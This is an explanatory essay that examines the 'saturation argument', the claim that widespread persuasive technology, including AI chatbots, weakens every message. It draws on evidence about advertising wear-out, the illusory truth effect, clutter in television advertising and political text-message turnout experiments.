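# Does the spread of persuasive technology make all persuasion less effective? The saturation argument and the evidence from advertising and media

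## What is the saturation argument?

According to the saturation argument, the more persuasion there is in a society, the less each persuasive message achieves. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by AI, Jones and Bergen (2024) distinguish persuasion from coercion by defining it as influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person can in principle resist. Advertisers, political campaigns, charities, governments and swindlers all use persuasion, and new media, from print to targeted online advertisements, have let them reach more people for less money. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write persuasive text and hold persuasive conversations at very low cost. The saturation argument offers a reason to worry less about this.

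If a household gets one sales call a year, somebody answers, listens out of curiosity or politeness, and now and then buys. If it gets ten a day, the family stops answering unknown numbers. When somebody does pick up, the pitch is familiar, another caller quoted a lower price last week, and everyone in the house knows that a "courtesy call" is a sales call. The chance that a call leads to a sale drops from fair to almost none.

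Written out, the argument runs:

1. Persuasive technology makes messages cheaper to produce and send, so persuaders send more of them.
2. The people on the receiving end have roughly the same time, money and votes as before.
3. As messages multiply, each one therefore has less effect, because its recipients miss it, have heard it already, hear it contradicted or have learned to distrust it.
4. Experiments measure persuasive AI before it has spread, on people who meet one message or one chatbot at a time.
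5. So the experiments overstate what each message will achieve once the technology has spread, and persuasive AI is less dangerous than they suggest.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Its conclusion also moves from what each message achieves to how much harm all the messages do together, without justifying that step.

### Total, average, marginal and cross effect

The total effect is the whole change in belief or behaviour that all the messages produce. The average effect is the total divided by the number of messages, and the marginal effect is the change that one more message produces. Suppose that one sales call in 20 ends in a sale when a household gets one call a year, and one in 2,000 when it gets ten a day (invented figures). The average effect falls a hundredfold, but the household goes from 0.05 purchases a year to about 1.8 because it now gets 3,650 calls. The marginal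 effect may be lower than the average, and even negative if the next call makes the household disconnect its phone. The total effect is what matters for the household's savings, and it has risen steeply even though each call has become nearly worthless to the caller.

A fourth quantity, the cross effect, matters more to the argument than any of these. It is how much force one persuader's message gains or loses because other persuaders send more. Premise 3 requires the cross effect to be negative. Diminishing returns, where a persuader's hundredth message adds less than the first, do not imply that it is negative.

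Write $E(x, z)$ for the effect that one persuader gets from sending $x$ messages while everybody else sends $z$. Under diminishing returns, the marginal effect $\partial E/\partial x$ shrinks as $x$ grows. Under a negative cross effect, it shrinks as $z$ grows:

$$\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial x\,\partial z} < 0$$

Now take $E = \sqrt{x}$. A persuader who goes from 100 messages to 400 only doubles the effect, from 10 to 20, so returns diminish quickly. But $z$ is not in the formula, so a thousand new persuaders could each get the full effect of a first message without reducing the effect of existing persuaders' messages. A firm that finds its fiftieth advertisement selling less than its first therefore cannot tell from this whether its rivals' advertisements weaken its own.

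### How researchers measure these effects

Researchers cannot observe a message's marginal effect in a single person, because nobody can both receive the message and not receive it. They usually run a randomised experiment instead, randomly assigning some people to receive the message and others to a control group that receives nothing or something irrelevant. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else, so if they differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the message is the likely cause.

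Researchers usually report the difference in percentage points. If 40 per cent of the control group supports a policy and 44 per cent of the group that saw the message does, the effect is four percentage points, which is a ten per cent increase on the original 40. Researchers use the same unit for differences between two scores on a scale from 0 to 100. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in *Nature* that randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot favouring either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her.

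In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay on AI and elections, Simon and Altay (2025) quote a meta-analysis by the political scientists Kalla and Broockman, who pooled the results of 40 field experiments (experiments run in real campaigns). Their average estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

An ordinary experiment measures a message's marginal effect at the level of persuasion participants already experience. To measure the cross effect, researchers must vary that level too. If a message raises support by four points among people who have seen little else, but by one point among people who have just seen twenty messages from other persuaders, the cross effect is minus three points. The zero effect from the 40 field experiments can't replace this comparison, because it is equally consistent with crowding having weakened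 campaign messages and with those messages never having had much effect.

### Four mechanisms

The household with ten calls a day had several reasons for not buying, and they are separate mechanisms with separate predictions.

Repetition is the narrowest explanation. A pitch has less effect each time the same person hears it, which advertising researchers call wear-out. If this is what weakens messages, the loss should depend on how many times a person has heard a particular message, and a new pitch should restore the effect. A tenth exposure that worked as well as the first would count against this explanation, and some psychological research points that way. Jones and Bergen note findings that mere exposure can make a claim more believable because it has become familiar. Repetition also supports the saturation argument least, since it concerns a persuader's own messages. It weakens a rival's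 messages only where they are so similar that the audience takes them for repeats.

Scarce attention operates earlier, before anyone has weighed the message. In the simplest model, a person notices at most $K$ messages a day, $N$ arrive, and each has a $K/N$ chance of being noticed. Doubling $N$ halves that chance. This is a true cross effect, and in this model the total stays flat however many messages persuaders send. If the mechanism is right, the losses come entirely from messages nobody notices, and a message that is noticed works as well as ever. It would be wrong if the number of messages people notice rose in step with the number sent. Experiments that pay participants to read a text or talk to a chatbot cannot detect this mechanism, because the participants are paid to give the message their attention. Simon and Altay raise this doubt about the AI experiments, noting that it remains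 unclear whether people would engage with the chatbots in the same way unpaid.

Rival campaigns can offset each other even if everyone reads every message. If one campaign pushes opinion up five points and the other pushes it down five, opinion stays where it was, even though neither campaign has become less persuasive. Offsetting therefore predicts little net movement while both sides speak and a large movement once one of them stops. The explanation would fail if opinion stayed put after one side withdrew, or if people who heard both sides ended up where one side alone would have taken them. It also covers only messages that conflict (an advertisement for car insurance doesn't offset a message about immigration). Offsetting can support the reassuring conclusion about danger without premise 3, but only as long as the rivals stay evenly matched.

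Saturation could also weaken persuasion through learning. People who have dealt with many persuaders come to recognise their motives and tactics, and researchers call this persuasion knowledge. If it makes people wary, they should resist even a new, noticed and unopposed message from a persuader they have never met, and the most experienced people should resist most. If heavily solicited people respond to a new message as strongly as sheltered people do, this mechanism is not at work. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, reports a result that goes against a simple version of it, in which knowing that a machine wrote a message puts readers on guard. In an experiment with over 1,500 Americans, some policy messages carried a label naming AI as the author and others a label naming a human expert. Most participants believed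 the labels, but the labels made no difference to persuasion, and the messages shifted views by almost ten percentage points on average. An experiment with a single label cannot show whether years of dealing with such messages would make readers more resistant.

### Who makes the argument

The writers who come closest to the saturation argument defend different parts of it. The oldest part comes from Herbert Simon's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). Simon argued that information uses up attention as rabbits use up lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long extracts from the essay and the discussion that followed it. In these extracts, Simon adds that recipients bear most of the cost of information, and he urges his friends to include their reading time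 when they work out what their newspaper costs them. He also gives his father's rule, never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman, as an example of the defences ordinary people use.

Simon was writing about how to design organisations so that managers are not overwhelmed by reports. He provides premise 2 and hints at the wary audience, but he does not claim that persuasion weakens as it spreads. Scarce attention alone does not imply that it does, because recipients may give what attention they have to the most gripping messages, and the messages that get through could then be more persuasive than before.

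Half a century later, the communication researcher Felix Simon and his colleagues applied the idea to AI. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that demand limits how much misinformation people consume far more than supply does. By its reasoning, extra supply spreads further only if misinformation was scarce before or if many people wanted it and could not find it. Neither is the case, since false stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user sees very few of them, and a small, very active group accounts for most of the consumption. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that demand differs between countries. Attention is also finite, which limits how many things can go viral. The paper estimates that misleading content is so rare compared with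 reliable content that its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content before it gained the upper hand.

This argument is much more about how much misinformation people see than about how it affects them. The paper acknowledges that its evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media. It also sets aside, as entirely speculative at the time, the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them falsehoods. By 2025 Simon and Altay had included human-AI relationships in their list of common arguments for alarm.

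That later essay contains the clearest statement of a cross effect, in which a message is less effective when many others are circulating. Simon and Altay write that voters in an election are already overwhelmed with messages, so more content from any source is "another drop in the ocean", but that AI content could have a stronger impact where few messages circulate.

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. They expect that most people will continue to consume little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that durable, large-scale change in public opinion will remain difficult. They emphasize how hard persuasion already is, which supports calm about AI but is a different claim from saturation. If persuasion is merely hard, an unusually persuasive machine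 may overcome the difficulty, whereas under saturation its advantage will shrink as others imitate it. Nyhan and colleagues do expect large effects where AI relaxes the limits on production and monitoring for actors with few resources, and where states that control its development can build their preferred narratives into the technology.

### The opposing worry

Researchers who expect AI to change who wins contests of persuasion tend to think it may change the quality of messages, not just add more similar ones. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* compares the danger to sugar, which satisfies a craving more intensely than the foods the craving evolved for. Jones and Bergen suggest that a good enough search might likewise find "supernormal arguments" that appeal to people's sense of what is plausible without staying close to the truth.

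*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to take machine search for persuasive messages seriously. It models finding a persuasive message as a mathematical problem and proves that the problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Adopting a good message that somebody else has found is easy. If persuasion has taken a lot of effort because good messages are hard to find, then machines that find them easily would produce better messages as well as more of them. But the proof covers both human and artificial persuaders, so it explains why the search is hard without showing that AI has made it easier.

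Others accept that single messages may be weak. In *Can AI persuade us?*, Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan argue that the main risk lies in the scale, speed and coordination with which persuaders can deploy AI content. A network of automated accounts can repeat one narrative until it looks like general agreement. If that works, each post makes the others more persuasive, so the cross effect among allied messages is positive and premise 3 is wrong about its sign. The cases they cite, such as accounts linked to a China-based operation that posted polarising material on both sides of politics, show that people attempt this but not how many minds it changed.

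Jones and Bergen accept that AI content for the two sides of a question may cancel out, and they list competition and saturation among the reasons why laboratory effects may not carry over to whole societies. But some of their examples would remain troubling even if saturation occurs. Language models may become the main way people reach the web, summarising pages and answering questions, and people reading a biased summary would then see no rival message on the same screen. Dating apps have begun to suggest messages to their users. If many people accept the suggestions, and the suggestions are better than what they would have written, the apparent standard of conversation rises. A charming message then makes less of an impression than it used to, while people who prefer to write their own messages are at a disadvantage if theirs are ordinary, and may find it hard to form a connection at all.

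## Does a message lose force when it is repeated?

The first few times a person encounters a message, each repetition usually makes it more effective. Advertising researchers call this wear-in. Wear-out comes later, when further repetition makes the message lose force. How much this limits persuasion depends on how soon it begins and whether persuaders can avoid it by varying the message slightly.

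### Wear-in and wear-out

The usual explanation of how repetition changes a message's effect is the two-factor account, which the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed in 1970. People are a little uneasy about anything unfamiliar. With repeated exposure, the unease fades and they learn what it is, so they like it more, but they also get bored. Most of the learning happens in the first few exposures, while the boredom keeps building, so the message's effect rises to a peak and then falls.

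Let $L(n)$ be the gain from familiarity and learning after $n$ exposures, and $T(n)$ the loss from tedium. The total effect is then

$$E(n) = L(n) - T(n)$$

Suppose, using invented formulas, that $L(n) = 10(1 - 0.5^n)$, so that each exposure adds half of the remaining gain, and that $T(n) = 0.1n^2$. The effect, $L(n) - T(n)$, is 4.9 after one exposure and 7.1 after two, and it peaks at about 7.9 after three. Each exposure after the first adds less than the one before, but the total doesn't fall until the fourth. After eight exposures the effect is about 3.6, which is lower than after one.

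Chae, Bruno and Feinberg (2019) draw the same distinction in *Wearout or Weariness?*, a study of a large online advertising campaign. They use "weariness" for when additional exposures have a negative marginal effect, and treat milder declines as wear-out. The difference matters more as messages get cheaper. An advertiser who pays for every exposure will stop when the next one brings in less than it costs. If exposures cost almost nothing, even a tiny gain is worth having, so the advertiser has a reason to stop only when weariness sets in.

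In *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion* (1979), John Cacioppo and Richard Petty repeated a persuasive message different numbers of times and recorded people's thoughts about it and their agreement with it. In their second experiment, as described by Claypool et al., agreement rose and counter-arguments fell between one exposure and three. According to *Repeated Messages*, a summary of the 1979 paper, unfavourable thoughts returned with more repetition, and neutral thoughts increased throughout. Tedium would explain the returning objections, and so would reactance, the urge to resist pressure.

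The same experiments complicate the "learning" half of the two-factor account. The number of arguments people could recall barely correlated with how far their attitudes moved, so better recall did not explain the change. Cacioppo and Petty thought that hearing the message a second and third time gave people the chance to work out what followed from the arguments and see that they were good. If wear-in works this way, it should favour persuaders with good arguments.

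Later research is less reassuring on this point. Claypool et al. cite experiments by Garcia-Marques and Mackie (2001) in which people processed repeated messages less analytically than new ones. *The impact of repetition-induced familiarity on agreement with weak and strong arguments* reports three studies in which participants saw arguments either once or twice. When they gave the content little thought, repetition made both weak and strong arguments more persuasive. People presumably give most advertisements and much political material similarly little thought.

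### How many exposures does it take?

In experiments, a message can gain force over several repetitions before it loses any. *Advertising Repetition* (2015), a meta-analysis by Schmidt and Eisend, found that people's attitudes were most favourable after about ten exposures. Recall rose linearly and had not levelled off by the eighth exposure.

Repetition itself may not wear out recall. Craig, Sternthal and Leavitt (1976), in *Advertising wearout*, showed people print advertisements a very large number of times and tested their memory for the brand names. Their first experiment reproduced in the laboratory the wear-out observed in natural settings. Their second controlled for inattention and reactance, and the wear-out disappeared. People who had seen the advertisements most often remembered the brand names at least as well as people who had seen them less.

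In that experiment, the message lost force because people stopped looking at it or started to resent it, not because repetition itself had weakened it. However, remembering a brand name is a limited measure of persuasion, since someone may remember the name and still avoid the brand.

Annoyance at repetition may also be temporary. Ann Kronrod and Joel Huber reported in *Ad Wearout Wearout* (2019) that annoyance with a heavily repeated advertisement faded faster than memory of the brand, so the repetition helped the brand later. A researcher who measures liking right after the last advertisement could therefore find wear-out in a campaign that will help the brand a few weeks later.

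There is also little reason to expect one number of exposures to work best everywhere. WARC, a marketing publication, describes research by Jennifer Lee Burton and three co-authors whose results depart from media planners' convention of three to ten exposures. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the proliferation of media in consumers' lives. If they are right, the best number of repeats for an advertisement depends on how many other messages compete for its audience's attention.

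### Why repeated claims seem truer

People can get tired of a slogan and still believe it. The illusory truth effect, the finding behind Jones and Bergen's remark about mere exposure, is the tendency of people to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. In a typical experiment, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals". Later they rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones, and they rate the repeated ones as truer on average.

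The leading explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. If so, anything else that makes a statement easier to read should also make it more believable. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* cites experiments in which people found statements more believable because the colour contrast made them easier to read. The paper itself reports that repetition increases belief even among people whose existing views contradict the claim.

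*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants to estimate how much repetition makes a statement seem truer. After correction for publication bias (the over-representation of large or significant results among reported studies), the estimated effect was 0.37 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If truth ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement is rated truer than about 64 per cent of new ones.

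The correction was needed because an earlier review had found that 96 per cent of studies of the effect reported statistically significant results, which is hard to believe if researchers were also publishing their failures. Many of the older papers also left out basic statistics, so Ye and colleagues had to fill in standard deviations for 136 of their 366 effect sizes and correlations for 282. When they used much higher or lower values, the estimated average effect stayed between 0.35 and 0.44. That average looks solid, but results varied so much between studies that it is a poor guide to any particular claim or audience.

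Some of this variation comes from differences in the first encounter, including its length, the task people were doing, and any cues about whether the statement was true. In one line of research, a label that plainly called a claim false eliminated the effect, while a label saying that fact-checkers disputed it did little. Repetition did not reliably make headlines phrased as questions seem more true. Ye and colleagues say the same of extremely implausible statements, although Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite work in which repetition did make highly implausible statements seem more true. They also cite evidence that the effect can persist after a month's delay and appears even when a statement contradicts what people already know.

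The saturation argument would predict that this advantage shrinks as the share of advertising grows, because people who know that most of what they read comes from advertisers should stop treating familiarity as a sign of truth. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues tested this in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (2025). In their first experiment, 527 people read 60 statements about products with made-up brand names. Some statements were labelled as advertising, others as the results of scientific studies, and a few had no label. Advertising made up 20 per cent of the statements for one group and 60 per cent for the other. Everyone then rated the truth of those 60 statements and 60 new ones.

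In an experiment where two groups saw different shares of advertising, repeated statements seemed truer to both groups. The share of advertising made no detectable difference, although the experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small one. In earlier research with the same proportions, participants who had seen mostly advertising were much more likely to guess that a statement came from an advertisement. People in this experiment probably noticed the proportions too, but they apparently did not use that knowledge when they judged what was true.

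In the second experiment, participants judged the truth of each statement as they first read it. Repetition then no longer made statements seem truer, again regardless of how much advertising participants had seen. This is a serious limit on the illusory truth effect, but more advertising would not produce it by itself, because people reading a page full of advertisements rarely stop to assess each claim.

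Bell and colleagues changed the share of advertising for a few minutes and kept the total number of statements fixed, so their result doesn't rule out a slower change in people exposed to advertising for years. They also mention earlier evidence that a single message repeated many times can stop seeming truer than a new one, or even seem less true, once people see the repetition as an attempt to persuade them.

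The advantage of repetition could also shrink as persuasion spreads, because a statement feels easy to process only by comparison with others. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* cites an experiment in which the effect appeared reliably only when people rated repeated and new statements together. If every persuader repeated every claim equally often, no claim would feel easier than the rest and repetition would stop helping anyone, which would be a negative cross effect. But persuaders do not repeat themselves equally. A government or large company that can repeat a claim a thousand times would keep its advantage over a critic who publishes a correction once, and that advantage would grow if only the government or company adopted a technology that makes repetition cheaper.

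### Can new versions restore the effect?

If wear-out affects only the advertisement that is repeated, a persuader can avoid it by making a new one. Generative AI (models that produce text, images or video on request) would then remove most of this limit on persuasion, since it can produce a hundred versions of an advertisement for little more than the cost of one.

*Predicting the Effectiveness of Different Strategies of Advertising Variation* (Schumann, Petty and Clemons, 1990) describes some early evidence that varying advertisements helps to hold viewers' interest. In a 1969 study by Grass and Wallace, viewers pressed a foot pedal to keep a television picture clear, and the researchers took frequent pressing as a sign of interest. After six showings of one commercial, interest was falling fast. Viewers who saw six different commercials for the same product showed no significant loss of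 interest. The study did not measure what viewers thought of the product. In a 1987 study that did measure attitudes, varied advertisements improved recall of the brand but did not make people like it more.

Schumann and his co-authors ran two experiments to find out when variation helps. University students watched a slide show with recorded sound that alternated programme segments with advertisements, including several for an invented pen called the Omega 3. Some students expected to choose a free pen afterwards and believed that the Omega 3 would soon be on sale in their city. The others were promised a different gift and told that the pen would be available only in a distant part of the country. Petty and Cacioppo's theory of persuasion predicts that people will weigh the arguments if they have a stake in a decision and will otherwise go by surface impressions.

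The first experiment, with 294 students, used versions of the pen advertisement that differed in endorser, typeface and layout but made the same six arguments in slightly different words. Among students with no stake in the pen, those who saw one version four times liked the pen less than those who saw it once. Those who saw four different versions liked it as much as those who saw only one advertisement. Changing the design made no difference to students who had a stake.

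The second experiment, with 200 students, kept the advertisements' design fixed and varied the arguments, with each advertisement using two from a pool of ten. This time the variation affected only students with a stake. Those who saw three advertisements with different arguments liked the pen more than similar students who saw only one. They also liked it more than students who saw the same advertisement three times, but that difference was smaller and only marginally significant.

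In both experiments, the benefit of variation disappeared at higher exposure. Students who saw eight designs of the pen advertisement liked the pen no better than students who saw one design eight times, and five sets of arguments did no better than one set repeated five times. Nobody in the varied conditions saw the same advertisement twice, so the wear-out there could not have come from repeating a single advertisement.

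Schumann and colleagues suggest that students in the first experiment may have tired of the theme, since all eight versions had a person from some profession recommending the pen. The evidence is thin, because each condition had only 20 to 30 students and attitudes were measured straight after a short slide show. Showing eight advertisements for one pen in about twenty minutes also puts them much closer together than in a normal campaign, so the effect of variation might last longer when exposures are days apart.

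If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, AI would delay wear-out but not prevent it. A generative model can most easily vary faces, colours and phrasing, which helps with audiences who do not care much about the product. Audiences who do care need new reasons, and a product such as a pen has a limited number of merits to cite, unless the persuader invents some. AI could also change the theme much more thoroughly than by swapping professions, and Schumann and colleagues thought that more complex variation might delay or prevent the negative reaction.

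Rewording a message might also let a persuader make it more believable through repetition while boring the audience less. One theory that Ye and colleagues discuss attributes the illusory truth effect to stronger links in memory between the ideas in a statement, and it requires repeated statements to convey the same meaning. On this view, a claim that appears in fifty different posts could keep seeming truer even if no reader saw the same post twice. The paraphrased claim would probably be somewhat harder to process than one repeated word for word. Chatbots routinely rephrase their case from one conversation to the next.

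Schumann's advertisements were all human-made. Comparing click rates for AI-made and human-made advertisements would not show whether AI-made variations keep a repeated message from losing force, because a higher click rate may only mean that the AI made a better advertisement. A proper test would randomly assign customers to see one advertisement repeatedly, several human-made versions, or several AI-made versions, with the same total number of exposures in each group. It would also track their purchases for some weeks, long enough for any annoyance to fade.

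Theme wear-out could also affect rival persuaders. If people can tire of a formula even when each advertisement varies it, several companies using that formula might make it less effective for one another. AI systems that write alike would make this more likely. Schumann's experiments involved a single brand, so they don't show whether boredom with one company's advertisements carries over to another's.

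## Does each message lose force when there are more of them?

Advertising researchers use "clutter" to mean the amount of other advertising or messages competing with an advertisement for attention. Clutter can weaken a message in two ways. People may never notice the message because they have changed the channel or stopped looking. Or they may notice it but later confuse it with a rival's, which researchers call competitive interference. For example, someone might remember a funny detergent commercial but buy a competing brand by mistake.

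### Unnoticed and misremembered messages

By 2002, advertisements and other non-programme material filled more than 16 minutes of each prime-time hour on American television. The working paper *The Effect of Competitive Advertising Interference on Sales for Packaged Goods* (Bonfrer, Danaher and Dhar, 2004) cites this figure and research suggesting that as advertisements become more numerous, viewers do more to avoid them, for instance by switching channels.

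Early experiments disagreed about whether clutter harms memory. Webb (1979) found that it reduced recall of brand names, while Brown and Rothschild (1993) found no such loss. Neither experiment included advertisements for competing brands. Burke and Srull (1988) included them and found that people remembered a brand's advertising less well, whether they saw the rivals' advertisements before or after it. Keller (1987) found that earlier advertisements for rivals made both the advertisement and the brand harder to recall, but did not show that people thought less of the brand. His 1991 follow-up did find that effect. It also found that the loss shrank when people saw a reminder taken from the original advertisement, which suggests that the memory remained but the rivals' advertisements had made it harder to retrieve.

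If messages weaken each other mainly because they are similar, the effect is far too narrow to support the saturation argument. A hundred new breakfast cereal advertisements would make cereal advertisements harder to tell apart, but they would mostly not affect how well people remember a charity appeal, provided people still noticed it.

These experiments are a poor guide to how much force messages lose in ordinary life. Bonfrer and his co-authors point out that the experiments mostly used students in a laboratory, who saw a few advertisements with no programme around them and so probably paid unusually close attention. Many of the brands were also invented or unfamiliar, and Kent and Allen (1994) found less interference for familiar brands.

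### Detergent and cereal in Chicago

Bonfrer and colleagues combined three sets of records for Chicago in 1991 to find out whether interference affects sales. The supermarket chain Dominick's, which had 86 stores and about a fifth of the area's grocery market, provided weekly sales of seven liquid detergents and 18 cereals. A monitoring service had logged the brands' advertisements on seven television stations. Audience ratings showed roughly how many households each advertisement could have reached.

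The researchers estimated each category's advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a one per cent change in advertising, while allowing for prices and in-store promotions. They let the elasticity depend on competitive clutter, $C$, which they defined as the share of rival brands advertising that week multiplied by the rivals' total advertising. (They measured advertising in rating points, where one point is an audience of one per cent of households.) The formula was

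$$\beta(C) = \beta_0 \times \frac{e^{\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 \log C}}{1 + e^{\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 \log C}}$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the elasticity a brand would have with no rivals on air, and a negative $\gamma_2$ means that rivals' advertising weakens the effect of the brand's own. For detergents, the estimates were $\beta_0 = 0.035$, $\gamma_1 = 4.929$ and $\gamma_2 = -0.982$. At the average level of clutter, $C = 133$, the fraction is 0.53 and the elasticity falls to 0.019. A detergent maker who doubled its advertising would then sell about 1.3 per cent more, compared with about 2.5 per cent more if no rivals were on air. For cereals, the elasticity fell by about 80 per cent, which the researchers attribute to the larger number of brands and the weaker position of the leading ones.

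They also calculated sales for a detergent with 50 rating points of advertising in a week when its rivals had 150 between them. If six rivals shared the 150 points, the detergent's sales would be 2.8 per cent above a reference level that assumes average advertising and average clutter. If only three rivals shared them, sales would be 5.1 per cent above that level. In the published version (2008), they likewise conclude that one more competitor on air often does more harm than extra advertising from existing ones.

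That conclusion is less secure than the overall loss. The definition of $C$ counts a new rival twice, because it raises both the share of brands advertising and their total advertising. In the working paper, a version of the model that used only the total fitted the detergent data almost as well. The estimate of the overall loss is also imprecise, since the estimate of $\gamma_2$ is only 2.3 times its standard error. The companies chose when to advertise, so something else about the busy weeks may have weakened their advertisements.

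Sales figures also cannot show why shoppers chose a brand. Someone who saw commercials for Tide and Surf and bought Surf may have confused the two commercials, which would be interference, or may have remembered both and found Surf's more convincing, which would be offsetting.

The working paper also claims that the brands advertised so much that they lost sales. According to the paper, if all seven detergents advertised equally, each would sell the most with about 15 rating points a week, whereas the average brand had 36. If so, extra advertising reduced the total effect as well as the effect of each advertisement. But households have a limited amount of laundry, so the seven brands probably couldn't all sell more by advertising less.

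Rivals' advertising can even increase a firm's sales. *Advertising in a Competitive Market* (Eric Anderson and Duncan Simester, 2013) reports a large randomised experiment with a retailer of clothing, home furnishings and sporting goods, in which a substantial segment of customers bought more from the retailer after seeing competitors' advertisements. *Time-Varying Effectiveness of Competitive Advertising* (Bonfrer, Braun and Danaher, 2019) notes that several other studies have found such gains, and examines how common and lasting they are in packaged goods. An advertisement for one brand may remind people that they need that kind of product.

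A gain in the retailer's sales is not quite a positive cross effect, but it means that a crowded market is not always bad for each seller in it. Marketing researchers also disagree about when brands should advertise. According to *Advertising Timing*, some recommend advertising when competitors are quiet, and others recommend advertising when competitors do.

### Denmark and Italy

Bonfrer and colleagues also cite a comparison between countries by Byfield and Nazaroff (2003). The average person in Denmark saw about 80 television advertisements a week, and Danish advertising scored 150 on an awareness index from the research company Millward Brown, on which Britain scored 100. In Italy, the average person saw about 300 a week, and the score was 50.

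Suppose the index measures awareness gained per unit of advertising. Total awareness is then proportional to the number of advertisements times the index, or 80 × 150 = 12,000 for Denmark and 300 × 50 = 15,000 for Italy. Italians saw nearly four times as many advertisements and had a quarter more awareness. If Denmark's awareness rose to Italy's level as its advertising did, the extra 220 advertisements would add an average of about 14 units each, roughly nine-tenths less than the average of 150 for the first 80.

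If the index instead measures total awareness, Italy's total was a third of Denmark's and the extra advertising looks actively harmful.

A comparison of two countries is very weak evidence. Danish commercials may have been better made, or longer, or shown in shorter breaks. Causation could also run the other way, because advertisers whose commercials are forgettable may buy more airtime to compensate. Italians may also have seen each brand's commercials more often, in which case some of the difference comes from diminishing returns to a company's own advertising.

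### Banner advertisements

Banner advertisements appeared on the web in 1994. One of the earliest, for the telephone company AT&T, is often said to have had a click rate of 44 per cent. Typical rates in later years have been well below one per cent.

The decline is real, but clutter is only one reason for it. In 1994 banners were new, and some people presumably clicked to find out what would happen. Those clicks would have disappeared as people got used to banners, even if the number of banners had never grown. The audience also changed from a small group of enthusiasts to almost everybody, and some users later installed ad blockers. In addition, one famous early banner is a bad baseline for comparison with later averages.

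A low rate can still add up to a large total, as with the household's sales calls. But clicks are a bad measure of persuasion. Somebody may click by accident, or see a banner, not click, and buy the product a week later. Political campaigns have the same problem with text messages, but there researchers can compare people's responses with what they went on to do. VoteAmerica's *2016 "cold" SMS voter registration test results* describes a programme that texted people a link to an online form, after which they could go on to an official registration site. Recipients submitted 23,621 forms, but the programme added only about 1,601 registered voters.

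A trial before the 2016 presidential election showed an even clearer mismatch between replies and turnout. Gold, Rosmarin and colleagues, in *2016 "cold" SMS GOTV test results*, compared texts that asked people to make a plan to vote with texts that helped them find their polling place. About 5.8 per cent of recipients replied to the planning texts and 3.5 per cent to the polling-place texts. The polling-place texts raised turnout but the planning texts had no detectable effect, so a campaign that chose between them by reply rate would have made the wrong choice.

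### Political text messages

American campaigns took up texting partly because people were already getting so many phone calls. Tech for Campaigns, a group that works on digital campaigning, cites an estimate of 26.3 billion automated calls in 2018, or about seven a month per person. It reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies sent 350 million text messages in the 2018 election cycle.

The 2016 trial took place when "cold" texting, or texting people who have no previous relationship with the sender, was still new in politics. It covered 1.2 million registered voters in seven states. Turnout was 52.2 per cent in the control group and 52.4 per cent among those assigned a polling-place text. Since the effect was only 0.2 percentage points, novelty is unlikely to have added a large boost that later campaigns could have lost.

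Haenschen, Mann and DeMora (2026) randomly assigned about 7.1 million people to receive cold texts or nothing during the 2018 midterm elections, then checked official voting records (Northeastern Global News, 2026, *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*). The texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people. Messages that mentioned only early voting got people to vote sooner but did not raise turnout.

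In 2020, the civic organisation VoteAmerica sent up to five texts each to 11.9 million people and found no significant effect on turnout. Firestone, Lauv and colleagues, in *VoteAmerica’s November 2020 cold SMS program encouraging in-person voting*, point out that voters were getting political messages from all sides. They also acknowledge that the control group, at 132,327 people, was very small. By a rough calculation, with a group that size, chance alone could shift the estimate by about 0.27 percentage points in either direction. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in 2018, so it is weak evidence that texting had stopped working.

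VoteAmerica's texts then worked in California's 2021 election on whether to remove the governor. May reports in *VoteAmerica's 2021 California recall election SMS program* that the texts raised turnout by 0.40 percentage points among those to whom the organisation sent one or more. This looks somewhat better beside the 2018 average than it should, because it covers only people who were sent texts. Still, if texts had been losing force simply because people were used to them, 2021 should have been the worst year. Crowding fits the sequence better, because a single state's special election presumably brought fewer competing messages than a presidential campaign.

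A comparison within 2018 points the same way. In Mann and Haenschen's *We sent 25 million "cold" text messages and ran 16 different RCTs*, texts sent before the November election, usually in a series of three, raised in-person voting by an average of 0.26 percentage points. In Georgia's run-off a month later, one text raised turnout by 0.39 points and two raised it by 0.57. The second text added less than half as much as the first, which is an ordinary diminishing return to one sender's messages. A single text may have done better in the run-off than a series did in November because the campaign was quieter, although the voters and the messages also differed.

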